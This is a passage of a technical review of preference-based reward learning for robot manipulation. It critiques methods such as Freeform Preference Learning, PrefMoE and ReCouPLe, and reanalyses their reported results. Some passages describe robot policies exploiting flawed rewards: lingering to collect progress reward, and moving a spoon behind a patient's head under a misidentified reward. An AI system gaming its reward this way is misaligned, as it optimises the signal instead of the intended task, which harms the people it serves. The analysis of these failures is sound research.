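Chen, Cao and colleagues also point out that their reward can favour lingering over finishing the task. The robot receives its current progress score at every step, and the attempt ends when it succeeds. With their discount factor of 0.99, staying at a score of 0.9 for 300 steps gives a return of about 86, while finishing within five steps gives at most 4.9. They partly counter this by lowering the scores of an attempt after three high-scoring failures in a row, but that can also remove credit for steps the robot performed well.

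Rewarding the change in progress avoids most of this incentive. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) combines such a reward with comparisons within each stage. Its program splits a pick-and-place attempt into reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. For example, contact with the object ends the reaching stage, and lifting it ends the grasping stage. The program compares two attempts at a stage only if the robot completed the stage before it, so it would never use a well-executed closing of an empty drawer in a comparison. The loss also includes simple measurements, such as the average distance between gripper and object, so it can distinguish better from worse attempts when both succeeded or both failed.

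During the subsequent reinforcement learning, the method adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward, where $\Phi$ measures progress within the current stage. If the arm hovers at $\Phi = 0.7$ and $\gamma$ is 0.99, it loses 0.007 per step, whereas adding $\Phi$ itself would give it 0.7 per step. The complete procedure reached success rates of 98.0% and 96.4% on two simulated benchmarks, but those figures also include the effect of imitation. The rules for splitting an attempt into stages need the positions of the gripper and the objects. A simulator provides these exactly, but with a camera they have to be estimated.

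## One overall verdict when several qualities conflict

In one attempt, the robot lays the table in 60 seconds but knocks the fork and the glass. In another, it takes 80 seconds and knocks nothing, but leaves the plate 3 cm out of place. Because both attempts are complete, a person comparing them doesn't have to weigh one stage against another, but still has to decide how much 20 seconds matter compared with two knocks.

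Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that conflicts like this, for instance between a faster and a safer trajectory, make a single overall verdict ambiguous. The argument has five premises:

1. People judge long tasks on several criteria.
2. Two attempts often win on different criteria.
3. The person then has to weigh the criteria against one another.
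4. Nobody states the weights, and they may shift from answer to answer or from person to person.
5. The label records which attempt won, but not which criterion decided it.

If all five hold, a label says little about whether the robot should hurry, take more care or place things better.

### How far the premises hold

The number of criteria depends only partly on the length of the task. Even the one-legged runner of Christiano and colleagues had two, movement to the right and height. Longer tasks tend to have more, because gripping and placing can each go well or badly. But people may care about only a few of these criteria, and there is no conflict if they care about only one. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) expect most real rewards to depend on a small number of features.

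The criteria conflict less often when good qualities tend to occur together. If speed, care and placement are unrelated, one attempt is better on all three in a quarter of pairs, and the criteria conflict in the rest. If the scores are normally distributed and each pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, conflicts occur in half of pairs, and at 0.9 in about a fifth. A robot early in training is probably bad at everything, so conflicts should become more common once it is competent and can get faster only by being less careful.

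A person can avoid weighing the qualities against each other by calling a tie. But the reward model then learns that the two attempts are equally good overall, which also implies something about how much each quality counts.

An experimenter can state the weights in advance, as Christiano and colleagues did for the runner. Unstated weights cause no lasting problem if they are stable, because the experimenter can infer them from enough labels. One label never shows which criterion decided it, but other labels can. For example, if careful attempts keep winning whether they are fast or slow, the labeler must be giving weight to care.

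### Three attempts that form a cycle

Suppose a person compares these three attempts:

| Attempt | Time | Knocks | Plate out of place by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 s | 2 | 2 cm |
| B | 80 s | 0 | 3 cm |
| C | 100 s | 1 | 1 cm |

Suppose three attempts rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on speed, B, C, A on care, and C, A, B on placement. If a person chooses whichever attempt wins on more criteria, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single score can represent these choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

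Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to one label per pair gives all three attempts the same score. Every predicted probability is then one half, and the total loss is $3 \ln 2$, or 2.08. Unequal scores give a higher loss. For example, if A scores 1 more than B and B scores 1 more than C, two of the labels add 0.31 each, but the preference for C over A adds 2.13, for a total of 2.75. The scores stay equal even if each label is collected a thousand times. But if the person compares A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A ends up 0.42 above C and 0.84 above B, only because of how the program chose the pairs.

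Counting the criteria each attempt wins is crude because it ignores the margins. Suppose instead that we deduct 0.05 points for every second, 1 point for every knock and 0.5 points for every centimetre. The totals are −6.0 for A, −5.5 for B and −6.5 for C, so the order is B, A, C and there is no cycle. No rule that gives each attempt a number and then compares the numbers can produce a cycle.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) argue that cycles occur in practice. They cite psychological research on individuals, including Amos Tversky's 1969 work, and point out that a group can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. Three annotators who each judge by a different criterion would produce the cycle above by majority vote. But the experiments used simulated preferences, so the results don't show how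 often people's judgements of robots form cycles.

They propose looking for a "minimax winner", a mixture of behaviours that no other behaviour beats more than half the time. In the example, the mixture is A, B and C with equal probability. To find it without a reward model, the robot makes several attempts, and each earns a reward equal to the share of the others it beats. The mixture is a sensible compromise between people who disagree, but a single household may be no better off with a robot that is hasty one day and slow the next than with one that always behaves as in attempt B.

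### When one score is enough

If the weights are stable, one score is enough, and each label narrows down the possible weights. A preference for B over A shows that two knocks outweigh 20 seconds plus one centimetre.

Weights that vary at random make the labels noisier, but more labels can often recover the average weights. Suppose the penalty for a knock varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 points from answer to answer. The person then prefers B to A whenever the penalty is above 0.75, which is 75% of the time. B is also better at the average penalty of 1.

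Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who answered or which criterion they had in mind. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model still ranks options by their average value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, and that distribution meets a mild condition. Shifting weights don't add noise of this kind, because a higher penalty per knock lowers the value of A and leaves B unchanged. The order was right in the example, but this isn't guaranteed.

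Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B by 1 point, while 20% hate knocks and prefer B by 10 points. On average, B is better by 1.2 points. But 80% of the labels favour A, so the model fits a difference of $\ln 4$, or 1.39, in favour of A. If the minority preferred B by only 1 point, the labels would be the same, but A would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from comparisons alone, however many there are.

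They show that the model ranks options by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an option wins against all the others. This assumes that the program draws pairs uniformly and that the model can give each option any score. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $\hat u$ for the learned score. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

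$$\sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b) = \sum_{b \ne a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b))}}.$$

The left-hand side counts the wins of $a$, and the right-hand side is larger for options with higher scores, so options with more wins get higher scores. Every attempt in the cycle wins half its comparisons, so they all tie.

The Borda count also depends on which other attempts are in the data. If 60% of people rank the attempts A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. The model therefore scores B above A, although most people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, the model would score A above B.

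### When people want different things

Weights can depend on the situation without causing a problem if the reward model's input includes the relevant details. A knock matters more with china plates than with plastic ones, and a single score can reflect this if the camera images show which plates are on the table. If they don't, the material of the plates is hidden context.

Differences between annotators are harder to handle, because averaging their preferences may produce a reward that suits nobody. Suppose half the annotators rank a fast attempt first, a moderate one second and a slow, careful one third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly, so all three attempts get the same score, including the moderate one, which nobody ranks first.

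Pairwise labels can't show that there are two groups here, since people choosing at random would produce the same data. Bıyık notes that comparisons are sometimes not enough to identify the separate rewards in a mixture, and proposes rankings instead. If people ranked all three attempts, the data would show that the moderate one always comes second. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) uses such rankings to learn several reward functions from data without group labels.

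Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the comparisons but learn a range of values for each option instead of one score. They tested this on chatbot responses with one set of labels for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the variation in value for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but 53% when the sets were combined. So the method can detect a conflict that nobody recorded. A similar measure for robots could flag attempts that people disagree about, but it would not show whose preference to follow.

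Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, address disagreement by training four reward functions on top of a shared transformer. A small network called a router looks at the segment $\sigma$ and assigns weights $g_k(\sigma)$ that add up to 1. The reward for a step is

$$\hat r_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r^k_t(\sigma).$$

An extra term in the loss keeps the router from relying on just one of the four reward functions. The table compares PrefMoE with the same model using only one. Each result is an average over the tasks in a group, with five runs per task.

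| Tasks | Annotators | One reward function | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping (normalised score) | 100 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (normalised score) | 100 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (% success) | 10 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

Yuan and colleagues report 84.3 for PrefMoE in the first row, but their six task scores average 83.5. They also write that the single function did slightly better in the medium-sized maze, but their results table has PrefMoE ahead by 65.1 to 60.4. On the robot arm, the average difference is smaller than the spread between runs, and PrefMoE did worse on two of the five tasks.

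The most relevant test varied the number of annotators while keeping the number of labels fixed. PrefMoE had almost no advantage with 10 annotators and a large one with 100, so its extra parameters are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the test didn't measure how much the annotators disagreed. PrefMoE was also more robust to randomly flipped labels, so its advantage may come from tolerating noise better.

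PrefMoE can learn that different criteria matter in different kinds of segments, which is useful when the weights depend on what the robot is doing. It can't represent two people who disagree about the same pair, because its router takes only the segment as input, not the identity of the person judging it. It also can't represent a cycle of preferences, because each segment still gets one total score.

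### Crediting the wrong feature

When a label doesn't record which criterion decided it, the reward model can also learn to reward something irrelevant. If every careful attempt in the recordings is also slow, a reward for slowness fits the labels as well as a reward for care. The robot may then learn to move slowly but still knock things over. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of error in three simulated tasks with 52,326 scripted comparisons each.

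| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. Along this path, the signed distance between spoon and mouth falls as the spoon gets closer and keeps falling if the spoon continues past the mouth. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, joint speed happened to correlate slightly with reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved reaching but didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was relevant to the task.

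Missing inputs also caused failures. In a separate feeding test, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe all the relevant features, but 4% of the time when the model couldn't observe the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

The scripted teacher always used the same reward, so conflicting or shifting weights can't explain these failures. A shortage of labels can't explain them either. They more likely happened because Tien and colleagues collected all the comparisons before training the robot, so nobody could reject a clip of the spoon behind the patient's head. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting labels during training and did well on a similar reaching task. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but Tien and colleagues also expect repeated labelling to help.

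### Asking for the reason

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to ask why the person made their choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, did this for driving styles. After each comparison of two simulated car trajectories, they asked which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible. This answer can add up to 2.8 bits to the single bit from the comparison. They model the chance that a person names feature $f$ as

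$$P(f) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Delta_f|)}{\sum_i \exp(\beta\,\theta_i\,|\Delta_i|)},$$

where $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the trajectories in that feature, $\theta_f$ is its weight in the reward, and $\beta$ measures how consistently people answer. People are therefore most likely to name a feature that matters to them and differs a lot.

Ten people answered 20 questions of each type. In new situations, they preferred the driving learned with feature questions to that learned from comparisons alone 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people's comparisons were also more consistent when accompanied by feature questions, with an estimated $\beta$ of 5.65 instead of 1.6. At a reward difference of 0.5, people would therefore choose the better trajectory 94% of the time instead of 69%. Basu and colleagues caution that their program had selected pairs that differed in only a few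 features, which may have made them easier to compare.

Peng and colleagues ask people for an overall preference, a preference on each feature, and a description of the features that mattered. They assume that unmentioned features were irrelevant to the choice, and create extra training pairs by swapping those features between the two options. If an option has six features and the person mentions two, swapping the other four in every combination turns one labelled pair into 16. This can go wrong if the preferred attempt was both faster and more careful but the person mentioned only care. Swapping the speeds creates a pair in which the more careful attempt is now slower, and the person might not prefer it.

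In a test of this method, 36 people compared mushrooms with six features. The full method learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than comparisons alone, especially when only one feature mattered. People who compared every feature without giving a description took longer and were more frustrated than people who gave only overall preferences. Those who also gave descriptions were not significantly slower or more frustrated than the overall-preference group, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference. Participants were told the exact reward weights, so the study doesn't show whether people can explain their own preferences. Mushrooms also have no sequence of steps, unlike robot trajectories, and a program can swap the colour of two mushrooms more easily than the speed of two robot recordings.

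Both methods need a list of features in advance. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) instead let people give reasons in ordinary language. Their example is a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If the large box is always red and the small one always blue, a reward model can fit every label using only colour. The reason "because it picks up the large box" identifies size as the feature that mattered.

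Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a vector $\psi$ and the task description into a vector $\omega$. A trainable network turns each trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$, and the reward is $\phi(\tau)^\top \omega$. ReCouPLe then splits the trajectory's vector into a part along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

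This also splits the reward into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel^\top \omega$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp^\top \omega$. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to $r_\parallel$ alone, so the stated reason has to explain the preference. One variant, ReCouPLe-EC, also pushes the two trajectories towards equal values of $r_\perp$. The other, ReCouPLe-IC, lets $r_\perp$ differ but encourages a larger difference in $r_\parallel$. A further term limits $r_\parallel$'s share of the reward so that $r_\perp$ doesn't shrink to zero.

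Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red when the task was picking or pulling, and always blue when it was placing or pushing. They then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still gave the preferred trajectory the higher reward, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Test with swapped colours | No reasons, one task | No reasons, several tasks | ReCouPLe-EC |
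|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, trained on two tasks | 54% | 60% | 82% |
| Placing, trained on two tasks | 83% | 82% | 94% |
| Picking, trained on four tasks | 54% | 71% | 77% |
| Pulling, trained on four tasks | 87% | 91% | 86% |

Adding the reasons as a second score, as Peng and colleagues did, reached only 62% on picking with two tasks. ReCouPLe-EC still reached 78% when only a quarter of the labels came with reasons. On a new pick-and-place task, it scored 66%, compared with 55% without reasons, but that is still a weak guide for training a robot.

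A program generated all the labels and reasons, and for the cubes it always gave the correct reason, that the cube was larger. People may give vague reasons, or reasons that did not affect their choice. The EC variant also handles conflicting criteria poorly. If a person prefers a slow attempt because it is careful, EC trains the model toward rating the two attempts equally on everything else, including speed. The IC variant allows the slower attempt to score lower on speed, as long as its advantage in care outweighs the difference.

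### Does separating the criteria only postpone the weighing?

Asking about each criterion separately doesn't remove the need to choose between them. If a robot can save 20 seconds only by risking a knock, someone has to decide whether the saving is worth the risk. Torne and colleagues let the robot's user make this decision by setting a target score for each criterion, so it comes later and may be made by someone other than the person who answered the questions.

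Choosing the weights after labelling can still help, because people who disagree about whether speed matters more than care may agree about which attempt was faster. Their labels on each criterion can therefore train the same reward model, and each household can then choose its own weights without relabelling the recordings. With three criteria and a weighted sum, each household chooses two ratios.

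Labels on separate criteria can't establish how much one quality matters relative to another. They may show that segment B is more careful than segment A and that A is faster, but not how many seconds avoiding a knock is worth. An overall comparison between A and B provides evidence about that trade-off. Peng and colleagues trained their reward model on both kinds of label and got the best results when they gave the two equal weight in the loss.

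## A robot experiment that replaced one verdict with several

Freeform Preference Learning, a method that Torne and colleagues developed at Stanford, keeps qualities such as speed, care and placement separate throughout training and use. People compare two complete attempts on each criterion. A reward model learns a separate score for each criterion, and the policy receives all the scores as part of its instructions. The researchers tested the method against policies trained on single comparisons, on tasks that included laying a table.

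### How the reward model learns several scores

Annotators watched two videos side by side on a web page. For each criterion, they picked the better attempt or called the two equal, and the program dropped the "equal" answers. For one task, moving a slice of toast to a plate, they first typed in the criteria they cared about. The researchers supplied a list for the other real-robot tasks, although according to another passage in the paper, annotators also wrote their own criteria for folding shorts.

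Write $l_k$ for the name of a criterion, such as "speed", and $y_k$ for the answer, which is 1 if the first attempt $\tau_1$ won on that criterion and 0 if the second attempt $\tau_2$ did. The loss for one pair is

$$\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln\Bigl(1+\exp\bigl(-(2y_k-1)\,[\,r(\tau_1\mid l_k)-r(\tau_2\mid l_k)\,]\bigr)\Bigr).$$

This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, summed over the criteria. In the cycle example, attempt A was 20 seconds faster than B and placed the plate 1 cm more accurately, but A knocked two things over and B knocked over none. A person therefore chooses A on speed and placement, and B on care. Suppose the model scores A higher by 1.0 on speed, B higher by 0.5 on care and, wrongly, B higher by 0.5 on placement. The losses are 0.31 for speed, 0.47 for care and 0.97 for placement. Training therefore corrects the placement score most, and nobody has to decide which attempt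 was better overall. Even the full cycle of A, B and C causes no contradiction, because each criterion has its own consistent order.

On the real robot, the reward model is a version of Qwen 3.5, a pretrained network that takes both images and text. It receives a question such as "What is the score for speed?" and images from two cameras, sampled at up to 20 moments of the attempt. It gives each moment a number based on that moment and everything before it, and these numbers add up to the attempt's score. Because the question names the criterion, one network can score every criterion, and it can treat "fast" and "efficient" as near-synonyms. For the simulated tasks, the reward model was a small network with a separate output for each criterion and no language input.

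### How the policy uses the scores

The policy learns by imitation. It trains on every stored attempt, good or bad, with that attempt's scores written into the prompt, and minimises

$$-\sum_t \ln \pi\bigl(a_t \mid s_t,\; l_1, r(\tau\mid l_1),\,\dots,\,l_K, r(\tau\mid l_K)\bigr).$$

It therefore learns what both careless, fast behaviour and careful, slow behaviour look like. The user asks for high scores to get good behaviour.

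The raw scores have no natural scale, so Torne and colleagues subtract the average over all attempts and divide by the standard deviation. If attempts average 1.0 on care with a standard deviation of 2.0, a raw score of 3.4 becomes 1.2. One of their example prompts tells the robot to put the cube in the bowl, then gives scores of −0.5 for the blue bowl, 2.0 for the orange bowl and −0.3 for the yellow bowl. The 2.0 means the attempt scored two standard deviations above average for reaching the orange bowl.

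After each round of training, the robot makes new attempts, people compare them, and both networks train again. In the shorts-folding task, annotators first looked at whether the robot made each fold. Once it folded reliably, they looked at wrinkles and at how well the finished shorts were aligned.

### The tasks and the two single-comparison baselines

All four real tasks use a Franka arm, a common research robot, with one camera on its wrist and another beside the arm. In the table-laying task, the robot puts out a large plate, a small plate, a cup and cutlery. Placing the small plate to the left of the large one counts as most formal, on top of it as less formal, and to the right as least formal. In the toast task, the robot should use a spatula. The third task is to fold a pair of shorts in half three times, and the last is to drop a cube into whichever of three bowls the user names.

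In one simulated task, object rearrangement, the robot must put a loaf of bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. In the other, bimodal square, it must put a square nut on the right-hand peg as quickly as possible. The demonstrations include fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right.

| Task | Demonstrations | Pairs compared by criterion | Criteria | Pairs × criteria | Single comparisons in the larger baseline |
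|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laying the table | 100 | 325 | 5 | 1,625 | 1,625 |
| Plating toast | 148 | 295 | 5 | 1,475 | 1,492 |
| Folding shorts | 138 | 239 | 10 | 2,390 | 1,336 |
| Cube into bowl | 0 | 250 | 3 | 750 | 800 |
| Object rearrangement | 300 | 70 | 5 | 350 | 350 |
| Bimodal square | 200 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 200 |

Both single-comparison baselines learn one score from labels of which attempt was better overall, then train the policy in the same way, with that score in the prompt. The smaller baseline uses as many pairs as Freeform Preference Learning but has only one label per pair. The larger one has about as many labels as Freeform Preference Learning, except on the shorts task, and each label comes from a different pair. The larger baseline is a demanding comparison because its one score for laying the table is learned from 1,625 answers, while each criterion's score in Freeform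 Preference Learning is learned from at most 325.

### Results on the real robot

Torne and colleagues report 20 trials per method on each real task, but the cube scores fit 21 trials better, perhaps seven for each bowl. Two further baselines don't use preferences. One imitates all the demonstrations, and the other also imitates the robot's own successful attempts.

| Training method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
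|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Also imitating successful attempts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Single comparisons, same number of pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Single comparisons, about as many labels | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 38 percentage points over methods that use success labels or single comparisons. That is the gap between the paper's method, which averaged 0.75, and imitating successful attempts, which averaged 0.37. The gap over single comparisons is 41 or 42 points. The abstract also mentions the two simulated tasks in the same sentence, but the 38-point figure comes from the four real ones.

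The table-laying scores can't be the fraction of perfect tables, because a success rate of 0.94 over 20 all-or-nothing trials would have a standard error of about 0.05, and the paper reports 0.02. Each item probably earned partial credit, so the 0.94 on this task and the 0.70 on the toast task don't measure quite the same thing.

The gap is clearest on the toast task, with 14 successes in 20 trials against two for the larger single-comparison baseline. Torne and colleagues use this task to explain why single comparisons fail. In one attempt, the robot picks up the slice with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. An annotator has no obvious way to say which attempt is better overall, but can easily say that the second was more hygienic and the first plated the toast better.

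The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for all the toast results. Imitating the demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 20 trials, and adding successful attempts raised this to 6. If the single score had been pure noise, the policy could have learned to ignore it and should have done about as well as plain imitation. The smaller baseline had no successes. That may be bad luck, or the overall verdicts may have consistently favoured something the test counted as a failure, such as using the fingers.

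The gap on the shorts, 11 successes against 6, is weaker evidence. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. The paper's standard errors reflect only variation between trials. Only the simulated experiments have repeated training runs, three per method, so nobody knows how much retraining would change the real-robot results.

### What more single comparisons changed

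Extra labels barely changed the average score for single comparisons, which went from 0.33 to 0.34, because a loss on the cube cancelled nearly all the gains on the other tasks. On the table, five times as many labels raised the score from 0.64 to 0.77, which took single comparisons from slightly below plain imitation to clearly above it. Successes rose from none to two on the toast and from five to six on the shorts. On the cube, the score fell from 0.43 to 0.19 with about three times as many labels.

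The cube results shouldn't count in this comparison. Dropping the cube into a random bowl succeeds a third of the time, and both single-comparison methods scored close enough to a third that chance could explain the difference. More labels couldn't have helped, because with one overall score the user has no natural way to ask for the orange bowl in one trial and the blue bowl in the next. Torne and colleagues designed the task to test steering and describe it as a diagnostic.

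Without the cube, the averages are:

| Training method | Average of table, toast and shorts |
|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.31 |
| Also imitating successful attempts | 0.40 |
| Single comparisons, same number of pairs | 0.30 |
| Single comparisons, about as many labels | 0.39 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 0.73 |

The extra labels now add 9 points, and the new method's lead over the larger baseline shrinks from 41 points to 34. The lead is still large, and the larger baseline was at a disadvantage only on the shorts, where it had 56% as many labels. The researchers say fully matching the number of labels there would have cost too much.

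These numbers also help identify what was wrong with the single labels. Under the estimate for randomly flipped answers, five times as many labels make up for an error rate of about 28%. On the toast task, the fivefold increase added only two successes, so either the annotators' overall verdicts were nearly random or random error was not the main problem.

The new method's lead over the larger baseline isn't greatest on the longest tasks, as we would expect if length made single comparisons weak. The data company Claru lists recordings that appear to come from this project. Its *put_cube_in_bowl_preferences* has 540 attempts in 1.2 hours, or 8 seconds each. Attempts average about 20 seconds in *plate_toast_preferences*, 29 in *setup_table_preferences* and 66 in *fold_pants_preferences*. The lead is 62 points on the cube task, 60 on the toast, 17 on the table and 25 on the shorts. Four tasks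 that differ in many ways can't establish a trend, and partial credit may narrow the gap on the table task. But the result fits an explanation based on conflicting criteria better than one based on the number of steps.

### Seventy single comparisons in simulation

On simulated object rearrangement, single comparisons worked well.

| Training method | Success on object rearrangement |
|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.04 |
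| Also imitating successful attempts | 0.09 |
| Advantage conditioning, from success labels and time | 0.17 |
| Weighted regression, from criterion scores | 0.18 |
| Single comparisons, 70 labels | 0.73 |
| Single comparisons, 350 labels | 0.79 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 0.84 |

The values 0.79 and 0.84 are indistinguishable given their standard errors of 0.06 and 0.09 over three training runs. Seventy answers, which carry at most 70 bits, were enough to take the robot from 4% to 73%. Annotators again had several qualities to weigh, because the task requires following an order, placing two objects and avoiding drops.

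Methods that relied on success labels stayed below 0.2. One was advantage conditioning, which Torne and colleagues adapted from the company Physical Intelligence. It gives the robot a reward of −1 for every step and −100 for a failed attempt, estimates the total reward still to come, and labels each action for the policy by whether it improved that total. Few demonstrations in this data set were complete successes, so this method and the filtered imitation had few successes to learn from. A person comparing two failures can still prefer the attempt that put the bread in the right box.

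The job may have been easier here than on the real robot because the networks received exact positions instead of camera images, and because the data included some perfect demonstrations, so the reward model mainly had to pick them out. According to Torne and colleagues, the policies trained on single comparisons arranged the objects correctly but often failed trials because they dropped them from too high. That fits their argument that an overall verdict hides individual faults, though here the hidden faults reduced performance by at most a few points, compared with 34 points on the real tasks.

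### Better labels or a better policy?

The weighted-regression row of the table complicates the comparison. This baseline used the same criterion scores as Freeform Preference Learning, but averaged them for each attempt and imitated high-scoring attempts more strongly, reaching 0.18. Changing only the policy training therefore lowered the score by 66 points, compared with 5 or 11 points for changing only the labels to single comparisons.

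An invented example shows how averaging could do this. Suppose an attempt scores 1 for each criterion it meets and −1 for each it misses. Over five criteria, a perfect attempt averages 1.0 and an attempt with one fault averages 0.6. If the weight is the exponential of the average, the perfect attempt counts only 1.5 times as much as the faulty one. When a tenth of the attempts are perfect and the rest have one fault, the faulty attempts still get 86% of the total weight in the robot's imitation. Researchers usually tune how steeply the weights rise in such methods, but the paper's formula has no setting for this, so a tuned version of this baseline might have done much better.

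The real-robot tests did not include weighted regression. They also lacked a simpler control, which would average the criterion scores into one number and put that number in the policy's prompt. The published experiments change both the clarity of the labels and the number of scores the policy follows, and this control would help separate the two effects. If the control did as well as the full method, the gain would come from clearer labels, whereas if it did no better than single comparisons, the gain would come from giving the policy several scores to follow at once.

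On bimodal square, the second explanation is almost certainly right. Freeform Preference Learning put the nut on the right-hand peg every time, in 253 steps on average. The single-comparison policies took 396 and 392 steps and succeeded 89% and 95% of the time. No demonstration showed a fast placement on the right, but the Freeform policy was trained on prompts with a high speed score and prompts with a high score for the right peg, and it could combine them. For a policy prompted with one overall score, the highest scores in training were paired only with the best recorded behaviour, which was slow. Even an overall reward learned from unlimited error-free labels wouldn't have changed that.

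An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm tries new actions, so it could discover that moving faster to the right-hand peg earns more reward, even when the reward is a single number. The gap therefore reflects the combination of a single score with imitation, and is weak evidence of how much information the labels contained.

Torne and colleagues also asked the same trained policies to use the left peg instead. They write that only their method can be steered like this, but in their detailed results the single-comparison baselines succeeded 97% and 96% of the time, though again slowly. The paper doesn't explain how, but the baselines were probably given a low target score, since attempts on the left peg, originally the wrong one, had presumably lost most of their comparisons. A single score can distinguish two options, but it fails with three bowls that have no fixed order of merit.

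### Who gave the labels, and in whose words

The paper's central claim about labels is that overall verdicts on long tasks are ambiguous and noisy. The direct test would be to show the same pairs to two annotators, or twice to the same one, and measure how often the answers agree, both on the overall question and on each criterion. Torne and colleagues appear not to report these agreement rates. They support the claim with examples like the toast and with the performance of the trained robots.

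According to the paper's list of contributions, three of its authors helped collect the real-world data and preferences. People who expect an overall question to be hard may unintentionally answer it less carefully or less consistently. Independent annotators who didn't know the hypothesis would have made the comparison more convincing.

The experiments also may not have needed the "freeform" labels in the method's name. On the toast task, annotators used 41 different labels, but these fall into only six topics. Across 295 pairs, plating quality came up 288 times, hygiene 284 times and speed 283 times. The researchers take the 41 labels as a sign that people judge by a wide range of criteria, but the annotators were evidently judging every pair by nearly the same few criteria in slightly different words, and a fixed list might have worked as well. Free wording should matter more when nobody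 knows the important criteria in advance, or when they change as the robot improves.

### The reward curves

Torne and colleagues plotted the scores from both kinds of reward model over one table-laying attempt. The criterion scores changed around the matching events, such as putting down the large plate or the cup, although these events weren't marked in the training data. The score learned from single comparisons spiked sharply near the end, when the robot wasn't completing any major subtask. The researchers call this an error in credit assignment, and it resembles the difficulty of dividing one label among many steps.

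This is one attempt, chosen as an illustration, with only some of the criteria shown. The names of the criteria must also help. A pretrained network given a question about the cup's placement can already recognise a cup to some extent, while "overall quality" doesn't refer to any particular moment. The late spike may not be a mistake in the usual sense, because the model scores each moment from the images up to that point and has enough information to judge the whole attempt only near the end. The labels also constrain only the total score.

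The spike can't explain why the single-comparison policies did worse. The policy's prompt contains the total reward for the complete attempt, so two reward models that give the same totals would train the same policy, even if they divided the reward differently between steps. A misplaced spike would harm training in a method such as PEBBLE, which uses the reward at every step.

The experiment also did little to test the problems with short segments, because annotators always compared whole attempts and never had to choose between a clip of reaching and a clip of carrying. Torne and colleagues say that segments from different stages would make an overall verdict even more ambiguous. That is reasonable, but they have no baseline that uses segments.

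### What the labels cost

Once an annotator has watched two videos, another question about them takes less time than a new comparison would. Torne and colleagues measured about 1.85 times as many labels per hour with several criteria as with single comparisons. At that rate, a pair with five criteria takes $5/1.85$, or about 2.7, times as long as a pair with one question.

This allows a comparison of the methods on equal human time, which neither baseline provides exactly. At that rate, the 1,625 criterion labels for the table took as long as about 880 single comparisons. An equal-time baseline would therefore fall between the two baselines tested, which had 325 and 1,625 comparisons, and the new method beat both. On the shorts, the 1,336 single comparisons would have taken slightly longer than the 2,390 criterion labels, consistent with the researchers' remark that they spent more time collecting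 the single comparisons.

Adding more criteria can save only a limited amount of time. If watching a pair takes a fixed time and each answer takes the same additional time, a speed-up of 1.85 with five criteria means that watching takes about 1.35 times as long as giving one answer. Ten criteria would then give a speed-up of about 2.1, and the speed-up could never exceed about 2.35. Longer videos would raise that limit because watching would take longer relative to answering.

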